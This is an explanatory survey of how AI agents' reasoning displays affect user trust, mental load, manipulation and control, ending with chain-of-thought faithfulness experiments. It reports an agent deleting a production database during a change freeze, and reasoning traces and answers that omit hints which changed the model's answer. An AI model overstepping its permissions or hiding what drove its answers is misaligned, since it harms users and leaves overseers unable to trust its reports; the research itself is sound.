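# Showing users the reasoning of AI agents: effects on trust, mental load, manipulation and control

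## What an AI agent can show its users

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a multi-step task on a person's behalf, which might involve searching the web, running code, editing files or paying for something. A chatbot, by contrast, gives answers and leaves any action to its user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy and takes actions toward goals its user has specified. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Agents' interfaces often show some of the reasoning behind their actions, and researchers in human-computer interaction are still working out how much of it users should see, and in what form.

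Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for the software behind its coding agent Claude Code, describes the basic mechanism as a loop. The model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of tools (functions it can call, such as "read this file" or "fetch this page"). It produces text, a tool call, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call, and that response is the report to the user. Some agents also draft a plan before they start.

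In Anthropic's worked example, a request to fix the failing tests for one file takes four turns. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls. A user who reads only the last message learns that the tests pass but not what the agent changed to make them pass.

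### One task, six displays

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) opens with an invented case in which an ordinary check of an agent's work misses its mistake. A teacher planning a field trip asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults, mentioning the ages on a hunch that youth tickets are cheaper. The agent finds a price. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the aquarium, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the pupils were state residents.

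The request was underspecified, so the agent had to make a choice the teacher had left open. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the agent's price "task-valid", meaning correct under the constraints the teacher stated. It was not "user-valid", because the teacher knew something about the pupils that made the price wrong for them.

Interfaces have six main ways of showing what an agent is doing or has done. The table imagines each of them for the teacher.

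| Display | What it is | What the teacher might see |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The full text the model writes while working, before its answer | Pages about finding the site, comparing ticket types and multiplying, perhaps with a line such as "the resident rate should apply" |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened account of the trace, which a model usually writes for display | "Found the ticket prices and worked out the group total" |
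| After-the-fact explanation | A justification that a model generates once the answer or action exists | "The total is 50 youth tickets plus 6 adult tickets at the prices on the aquarium's website" |
| Action log | The record of what the agent did: pages opened, tools called, files changed | Opened the aquarium's site; opened the ticket page; ran a calculation |
| Plan preview | The steps the agent intends to take, before it takes them | "Find the official site, look up youth and adult prices, add up the total" |
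| Approval request | A pause in which the agent asks the user to allow a particular action | "Buy 56 tickets at this total?" |

The reasoning trace is the most likely to expose the assumption, but it may not. If the model simply took the first price on the page, the trace won't mention residency, and even if the model wrote something about it while choosing between prices, that line is hard to find among all the others. A summary leaves out most of the trace, so the residency line survives only if the summarizing model treats it as important. The after-the-fact explanation has a similar weakness, even though every word of the one in the table is true.

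The plan preview comes too early to cover residency, because the teacher's request doesn't mention it and the agent has no particular reason to expect two sets of prices before it opens the ticket page. Previews are better at catching a misread goal. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, recommend them so that users can correct the system's interpretation in advance, particularly when a mistake would be expensive.

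The teacher checked something like the action log. The log leads to the page with both prices, but the teacher would have had to open that page, notice the second price and realize that it applied to some of the pupils. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues object to action logs in general because they rely on users to notice decisions that they never thought to specify.

The remaining option is the approval request, which at least reaches the user before any money is spent. Its value here depends on its wording. "Buy 56 tickets" hides the agent's assumption, while a line copied from the shopping cart, such as "50 youth tickets, state resident", would show it to the one person who knows it is false. Better still, the agent could stop and ask where the pupils live. But a complex task involves many such choices, and an agent that stopped at each one would hand the work back to the user. Grunde-McLaughlin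 and colleagues propose showing the alternatives afterward instead, and they later tested this design with users.

Real interfaces mix these displays, and the terms for them are inconsistent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for everything an interface provides about an agent's progress, from the plan to screenshots of the browser. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the raw record of actions and results. So a finding about "traces" may concern a model's written reasoning in one paper and a list of clicks in another.

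### Why a single prediction is easier to explain

Most methods for explaining AI grew up around systems that make one prediction at a time, such as a model that scores a loan application. *From Features to Actions* (2026) writes such a system as a fixed function, y = f(x), where x is the input and y the output. An explanation then has a clear job: identify which features of x, the applicant's income for example, pushed y up or down. An agent's behavior is instead a trajectory,

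τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ),

in which s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action it takes and o what it observes as a result. Each observation feeds into the next state, and the next action depends on that state. Once the resident price has entered the teacher's trajectory, the total, the budget check and the purchase all inherit it. An explanation of the last calculation alone would find nothing wrong, because the multiplication was right. Jang and Sundar list this compounding of early mistakes among the main risks of agents.

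Recording the whole trajectory is only a partial solution. Vineis and colleagues note that execution logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect readily, especially non-technical users. They propose explaining the run afterwards, with the explanation tied closely to the log. Their software splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it flags a mismatch if the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled without supporting evidence in the log. This is close to what the teacher needed, but it would work only if "the pupils are residents" were on the list of requirements, and the teacher's request gave no hint of it. The method can add requirements that emerge during a run, so it might still catch this one.

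Agents also differ from predictors in that their actions have consequences, some of them permanent. Wang and colleagues analyzed 695 documented incidents and compared two well-known ones. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation, which he could have ended at any time by closing the window. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent gave a candid account of the deletion, but the founder learned of it too late to prevent it. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between check-ins with them. The deployer sets that amount, so one user may be able to stop a harmful action while another user of the same model learns of it only afterwards.

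An agent can also show the choices it made that its user didn't specify. People delegate in loose language ("fix a piece of code"), and *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the agent to decide how to read the task, which actions to take and how to report them. The study presented 73 experienced users with scenarios in which agents departed from what their users expected. The failures that participants rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. Participants were judging described scenarios, so the study didn't measure which failures users notice in practice, but the pattern suggests a problem for any design that relies on users to catch serious failures themselves.

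*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the Vector Institute in Toronto, sorts the options partly by what a system discloses, when and to whom. A system can disclose the agent's goal, beliefs, plans, memory, tool use, governing rules and outcomes, and it can do so before deployment, during the run or afterwards. Developers want detailed records for debugging and auditors want evidence they can reproduce, while end users need plain explanations, a clear status and some recourse when things go wrong. The teacher had seen the agent's actions and result, but not its beliefs about the pupils, which in this scheme include the residency assumption.

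### What a display can do to its reader

Studies of these displays often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. People most often confuse trust with reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior of using the system's output. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A teacher with ten minutes to submit a budget may use a price from an agent even if it seems doubtful. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the other reasons people rely on AI. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what users do.

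*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by behavior. In this literature, overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. These definitions don't fit the ticket case well, because the advice was correct for the question as asked. Ibrahim and colleagues use a somewhat broader definition that also includes delegating decisions the user should have kept. For agents, overreliance also has to include accepting output that is accurate but unsuited to the user's needs, because otherwise the teacher's mistake would not count.

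Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Trust can also be calibrated separately for each function, which matters for agents that do many things. A user could reasonably trust the ticket agent to copy a price correctly but distrust its guesses about the class.

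An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which the paper describes as possibly the worst case. Testing for faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies instead, each with its own assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Part of the problem is easier with agents, because anyone with the log can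 check whether the agent opened the page it cites, but it is still just as hard to establish why the agent chose the resident price.

Even a faithful explanation takes effort to read. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its presentation demand. Researchers commonly split it into intrinsic load (the difficulty of the material), extraneous load (effort added by the presentation) and germane load (effort spent on understanding). A longer display can raise all three, so users who rate it as more demanding are not necessarily criticizing it.

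An explanation can also influence the user. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion uses transparent goals, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, where the system pursues an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By either account, the ticket agent did not manipulate anyone. It would have if it had steered schools toward more expensive tickets to earn a commission and presented them as the best value. However, researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation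 from legitimate influence (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Finally, user agency is a person's real ability to understand, alter, refuse or undo what an agent does for them. ("Agency" here is unrelated to "agent" in the software sense.) *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that deciding whether to use what an AI has made does not by itself give a user control over the action the AI carries out. The teacher approved the purchase but had no control over the choice that mattered. *Assistant or Actor* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, reports regret about delegating even when the agent had made no error. It interprets the students' accounts as a wish to set rules for what the agent may do alone, and to be told before the agent goes beyond them.

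More disclosure might serve all of these ends or work against them. The teacher could learn about the residency price in time, give up on page three of a reasoning trace, or read a fluent justification and buy with more confidence than before. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues write that listing steps in enough detail to expose errors overwhelms the reader, while a summary can hide those errors. Jang and Sundar expect badly designed explanations to cause both overload and misplaced trust, though their position paper offers no new experiment. Studies of actual users are needed to find out which of these outcomes occurs and under what conditions. They have to include cases where the AI is wrong, because a display that makes people accept everything will look like a success whenever the AI is right.

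## Theories of when explanations help, overload or persuade

Researchers have three main accounts of why an explanation can make its reader more or less careful. The first treats the user as someone deciding whether an answer is worth checking. The second starts from the limits of human memory, and the third from the ways a message can convince people without informing them. Researchers developed these accounts mostly for classrooms, advertisements and single predictions, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork.

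### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose someone must decide whether a maze has a route to the exit, and an AI says yes. With only that answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes work proportional to the route's length, whereas finding a route may take an exhaustive search.

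Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, a drawing of one route is little help, and Fok and Weld expect that the person would need to see all three. Similarly, when an agent reports the cheapest ticket, a link lets the user confirm its price but not rule out a cheaper one.

Most of the explanations that researchers have tested show what influenced a prediction, for example by highlighting the words that led a model to rate a film review as positive. Those words may be positive even though the review is damning overall, which Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". An answer can also be right when the reason given for it is bad, and a reader who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.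 In a maze, for example, a route that the AI made up after guessing the exit would be as useful as a faithful one, provided it reached the exit without crossing a wall.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies. On five of them, people working with an AI and its explanations clearly outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, and these were the only five whose explanations Fok and Weld classed as checkable. On three others, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did so without explanations too. The pattern illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known.

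*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly, also with mazes. In five experiments with 731 online participants, a simulated AI suggested one of four exits, typically with about 80% accuracy. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, where checking the route saved the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") helped less than highlighting. In an exploratory study, coloring the route differently after it passed through a wall eliminated overreliance. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

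Neither paper reduces the idea to a formula, but a simple one captures it. A user should check when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal the error, L the loss from missing it and c the cost of checking. Take the teacher buying aquarium tickets, and suppose that p is 10%, d is 80%, a missed error would cost $200 and checking takes time worth $15. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × $200 = $16, so checking just about pays. Now the agent adds a reassuring explanation that halves the teacher's estimate of p but leaves the real risk as it was. The benefit seems to be only $8, and the teacher stops checking. If a clearer display then cuts the cost to $5, perhaps by linking straight to the line about residency, even the overconfident teacher should check again.

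By no longer checking, the teacher is only $1 worse off on average ($16 minus $15), while the $5 check leaves the teacher $11 better off than not checking. Mild reassurance therefore matters less here than the price of checking. Halving the perceived risk can never cost a user who follows the rule more than c per decision, because an expected loss above 2c would still prompt a check. But if an explanation makes the risk look a tenth of its real size, the most a user can lose rises to nine times c.

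Different parts of a display change different terms in the rule. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) suggests that sources make checking easier, which lowers c, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The paper also separates attempted from successful verification, a difference captured by d. A teacher who opens the ticket page but overlooks the resident rate has put in the effort c without benefit. The value of c also varies between people. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists poor connections, paywalls and expensive mobile data among the things that make checking harder in low-resource settings.

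*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates a similar choice, in which users can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. If answers are simply right or wrong, and a right one is worth 1, verifying beats accepting in this model when p × d × s > c, where s is the chance that the user could solve the task unaided. The s is there because catching an error is worth less to someone who can't fix it. The simulated users also learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, since unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic signal. A user whose p is too low may therefore never find out and keep paying that $1.

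A more basic objection is that people can follow the rule perfectly and still make worse decisions than they would without the AI. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show this with an invented medical case in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. Treatment has a value of 1 for the 30% of patients at low risk, 3 for the 10% whose condition is severe, and −3 for the other 60%, whom it harms. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run some tests, and the average value of the decisions is 0.364, not counting the effort of testing. With an AI that flags all the severe cases and no others, the doctor treats the flagged patients. For everyone else, treatment now seems likely to do more harm than good and testing no longer seems worth the effort, so the low-risk patients who would have benefited go untreated. The average value falls to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%. The doctor is still better off overall, because the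 effort saved on testing outweighs this loss.

Chen, Lin and Huang prove that advice never lowers decision quality on average when there are only two possible states of the world. With more states, even making the advice easier to interpret can lower decision quality, because the advice then replaces more of the user's own investigation. These mathematical results don't show how often real users lose out this way. But they apply even to an AI that is never wrong, and the ticket agent's price was correct for the question as asked.

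### The limits of working memory

The checking rule treats c as a single number. Cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed in the 1980s to improve teaching, gives some idea of what determines it. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) begins by distinguishing working memory, which can handle only a few new items for a short time, from long-term memory, which can store a vast amount. Familiar material takes up little room in working memory. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from its letters. The strain on working memory depends on how many unfamiliar items a person must consider together because each affects the others.

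Intrinsic load therefore depends only on the task and the reader's expertise, so a better presentation can reduce extraneous load but not intrinsic load. For the teacher, working out how residency affects the total adds intrinsic load, while matching step 14 of an action log to a sentence in the summary adds extraneous load.

In 1998, Sweller and colleagues treated germane load as a third kind of load, the productive effort of learning, which could replace extraneous load. If it did, improving a presentation would leave the total load unchanged, but experiments kept finding that the total fell. They now use the term for the working memory devoted to the material's intrinsic load, so germane load no longer adds to the total.

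Cognitive load theory mainly predicts that cutting extraneous load helps, and that adding even accurate information to a display can do harm. In one experiment that Sweller and colleagues describe, learners who saw only a diagram of blood flow did better than learners who also saw text repeating its content. The second group had to read the text to find out that they didn't need it. Something similar might happen to a user who gets an action log and a summary of it side by side. Separating things that make sense only together also adds load, as when a geometry diagram sits apart from its solution, or perhaps when an agent's claim and its evidence are in different tabs. Guidance that helps novices can fail to help experts or even hold them back, so there may be no single best length for an explanation.

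Extra effort sometimes helps people learn, though. Students learned more from worked examples in geometry when the problems varied. The variety made the work harder, but the examples left them some spare capacity for it. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, find that capacity also limits the benefits of tests and of exercises in which learners produce their own answers. Both tend to help with simple material but often fail or backfire when learners must consider many things together. Primary school pupils learning to read a bus timetable, for example, did better with a second worked example than with a problem to solve. An agent that asks users to commit to an answer before it reveals its own might therefore help with a simple choice but get in the way of a complicated one.

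Critics of the theory doubt that anyone can tell useful effort from useless effort in advance, because the extra effort a longer display takes is classed as productive or extraneous depending on whether decisions improve. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the original experiments didn't measure load directly, and that researchers counted better learning as support for the theory. De Jong (2009) raises conceptual and methodological problems with the theory in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, and *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes the psychologist Kalyuga's view that germane load, as traditionally defined, may be redundant. The evidence is also disputed, and according to *Revisiting cognitive load theory*, studies clearly contradict the claim that practicing retrieval doesn't help people learn complex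 content.

A theory of learning may not apply here, because the teacher wants the right tickets and isn't trying to get better at buying them. The memory limits presumably still hold, but extra effort mostly improves later performance, so someone who delegates a task once may never benefit from it.

### Persuasion without information

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam, either all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more when the exam wouldn't affect the students, and their quality mattered more when it would. Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is that people who lack the motivation or ability to weigh arguments use the number of them as a shortcut. Users could take the same shortcut with a long reasoning trace, since they can see its length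 without reading it.

Statements can seem more believable when they are easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, found that people were more likely to believe a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" when its color stood out clearly from the background. Readers of a smoothly written explanation may likewise mistake ease of reading for understanding.

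Visible effort is a third cue, and probably the one closest to what agents display. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) simulated travel and dating websites, some of which showed the work they were supposedly doing while the user waited. People sometimes preferred these to sites that returned identical results at once. Buell and Norton attribute this partly to users feeling reciprocity toward a service that seems to involve a lot of effort. An agent's scrolling list of searches and page visits could produce the same feeling, whatever the quality of the answer.

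A reason that adds no information can still persuade people to grant a small favor. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the request ended with "because I have to make copies". *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites Langer's work as evidence that people's standard for a good explanation is "shockingly low". But when the person wanted to make twenty copies instead of five, the empty reason did no better than giving no reason.

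The persuasion account predicts that a display that looks thorough will make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Expertise may offer little protection. *VArify* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that even experts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong output too much when it came with helpful-looking visualizations.

The difficulty is predicting which cue people will follow. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders to fetch food. The robots behaved identically, but one expressed its thinking only in unlabeled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each action would be. People with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but still rated it as more intelligent, and many expected to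 be able to use the numbers later. Some people without that background took its "cryptic incomprehensibility" as a sign of intelligence. If the account can attribute trust to either the ease or the difficulty of an explanation, it can explain almost any result after the fact.

These shortcuts may also be reasonable. A long, careful argument usually takes a person more work than a short one, so length is some evidence of quality. A reader who relies on it is roughly estimating p. The estimate goes wrong with language models because they can produce a thousand words of justification for a bad answer almost as easily as for a good one.

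### Pitfalls, dark patterns and manipulation

Ehsan and Riedl had shown the robot's numbers in good faith and didn't expect them to raise anyone's trust. They use the term "explainability pitfalls" for harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended or anticipated, such as misplaced trust or people acting against their own interests. Dark patterns are designs deliberately built to trick users. The same display would become a dark pattern if a company took the robot study as a guide and added meaningless numbers to its product to win trust.

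Money is one reason someone might do this. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a market in which companies sell advertising space next to explanations. A rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview, and see a matching advertisement beside it. The company would have a reason to pad the explanation with unnecessary items that advertisers will pay for, which Greene and colleagues call "spam explanations".

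Intent is harder to judge when a company finds a pitfall and leaves it in place. Suppose a team adds a long reasoning summary to its agent because it seems more open, then notices that users approve more purchases when they see it. The team didn't add the summary to trick anyone, but if it keeps the summary because of the extra approvals, "unintended" no longer describes the effect well.

One can argue that an explanation is already manipulative if it raises trust without informing anyone. Gilpin and colleagues describe systems that become "trusted without being trustworthy" as a new form of dark pattern, whether they win that trust through nefarious means or through incomplete or inaccurate ones. In each case, something other than a reason has changed the user's mind. This also fits the definition from Akbulut and colleagues, in which manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity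 to reason.

The argument against calling an empty explanation manipulative when it raises trust is that manipulation requires someone with an aim. If no aim were required, a readable font would count as manipulation, because it also makes statements more believable. The trust might also be deserved. If the agent is excellent, an empty explanation could move users closer to the right level of trust, though only by luck.

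The second answer seems better if manipulation means covertly steering people toward a hidden aim, because the robot's numbers had no such aim. But under that answer, whether a display counts as manipulative depends on what its designers know and want, which users can't see. One rough test is whether the display would still work if its purpose were public. A link to the ticket page would still work if it were labelled "we show this so that you can check the price", but a padded summary probably wouldn't if it were labelled "we show this because people who see it buy more".

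### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts favor a short display that puts good evidence next to the claim it supports. They differ more on the changes in this table.

| Change | Checking costs | Cognitive load | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning with no new evidence | No benefit, and fewer checks if reading it takes time | More missed errors, especially among novices | More acceptance of right and wrong answers |
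| A link to a source | Helps people who open it | Helps if it saves them from searching for the evidence | Raises acceptance even among people who never open it |
| Higher stakes | More checking | Little help to a reader who is already overloaded | Quality of reasons matters more than quantity |
| Asking users to answer first | Less overreliance, because accepting the AI's answer no longer saves as much work | Helps with simple tasks and may backfire with complex ones | Less effect from surface cues, if it makes users think |

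The cleanest test of these theories is to lengthen the reasoning without adding evidence, because the reader has nothing to gain from the extra text. If readers then accept more wrong answers, that alone wouldn't show whether they were persuaded or overloaded, since an overloaded reader may give up and accept whatever the agent proposes. A persuaded reader should become more confident and need not find the display tiring, while an overloaded reader should report more effort and have no particular reason to feel surer. If people skip the extra text and check as often as before, the result would best support the account based on the effort of checking.

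## Tests of whether displayed reasoning is true to the model

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Their papers usually call the trace a "chain of thought".

### Planting a hint

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
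2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favors C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to C.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate, the number of switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint divided by the number of all switched answers.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

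In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. Another AI model judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

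These figures are much higher than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models' displayed reasoning has become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference between its two scores to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

The result depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young also tried a method that first searched each trace for telltale words and asked a panel of three models only if it found none. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the single judge, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. It seems that almost every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half made clear that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. In the other half, a user would see a clue about the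 influence, but also a derivation that makes it look unimportant.

Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to flag ethical violations. If so, traces probably leave out the influences on an ordinary errand more often, such as a user's passing remark about the likely price. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints to logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

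A faithfulness rate doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had a faithfulness rate of 68.3%, against 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, but hints changed its answers about twice as often (44.6% of the time against 22.4%). Multiplying the share of answers that switched by the share of switches that went unacknowledged gives roughly 14% for both models, so on this measure a user worried about hidden influences has no reason to prefer either.

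### The gap between the trace and the answer

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words that refer to the hint, such as "professor" or "grader". On average, these words turned up in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Trace acknowledges the hint (AI judge) | Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer |
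|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case. Its traces mentioned the hint 93.0% of the time but its answers never did, so a user who reads only the answer does not find out about the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful traces in the study, yet its answers mentioned hints far less often than those of Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the least faithful traces. Which of these two models is more transparent to users therefore depends on whether the interface displays traces or only answers.

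Young describes the gap as suppression, but it could also arise because the prompt asked the model only to select one option, and a brief answer leaves out most of the trace. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether answers omit hints more often than other, equally important parts of the trace. The word search also can't distinguish relying on the professor from dismissing the professor.

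Either way, the user of such a model doesn't find out about the hint. The same could happen with a reasoning summary, but Young didn't test summaries.

### Defining faithfulness without a hint

Hint experiments can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more general definition. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning trace and A the answer. In a faithful case, everything in the prompt that bears on the answer passes through the trace, P → C → A, and nothing takes a shortcut straight from P to A. This requires three things:

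- Sufficiency, or low H(A | C). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so this means that someone who has read the trace can predict the answer.
- Completeness, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is the information that the prompt adds about the answer for someone who has already read the trace. If it is well above zero, something in the prompt affected the answer by a route that the trace doesn't show.
- Necessity, meaning that A depends causally on C. Nobody can establish this by reading the trace. It takes an experiment that alters the trace and checks whether the answer changes.

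Suppose the reasoning in a trace supports B, but the model answers C because the professor in the prompt favored C. The definition correctly classifies this case as unfaithful because the trace predicts the wrong answer and the prompt explains the difference.

The definition catches influences that bypass the trace but can miss those that distort it. Completeness can be written as I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), which can never exceed H(A | C). A trace that ends by stating its answer therefore meets the first two conditions however the model got there. If the hint leads the model to invent a derivation of the hinted answer, and the model then copies its answer from the last line, changing that line would change the answer. The trace then meets the third condition too, even though it never mentions the professor.

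Jia and colleagues turned the three conditions into measurements and tested them on two models, whose traces acknowledged hints in 89.4% and 54.3% of switched cases. Most of the measurements they rely on ranked the models correctly, but one measure of necessity reversed them. With only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint experiment is too harsh. A trace has to compress a large computation into a few paragraphs, so it may leave out the hint and still describe the rest accurately. The paper calls this incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. In its main experiments, on three small models, at least 80% of traces failed the hint test, but many of those passed other tests. One of these tests checked whether the answer changed when the whole trace was replaced with three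 dots. In one setting, it changed about 60% of the time. The paper also found that a trace can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint, like the invented derivation above.

They then checked whether the hint would surface if the model tried the same question repeatedly. If n traces led to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces drawn from them does so is

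1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k).

If 2 of 10 traces mention the hint, a trace picked at random from them has a 20% chance of mentioning it, but the chance that at least one of five does is 78%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% with 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra traces barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more traces as evidence that models often leave out the professor's opinion for brevity. They may be right, but 90% over 16 traces could come from a chance of only about 13% per trace, and users normally see one.

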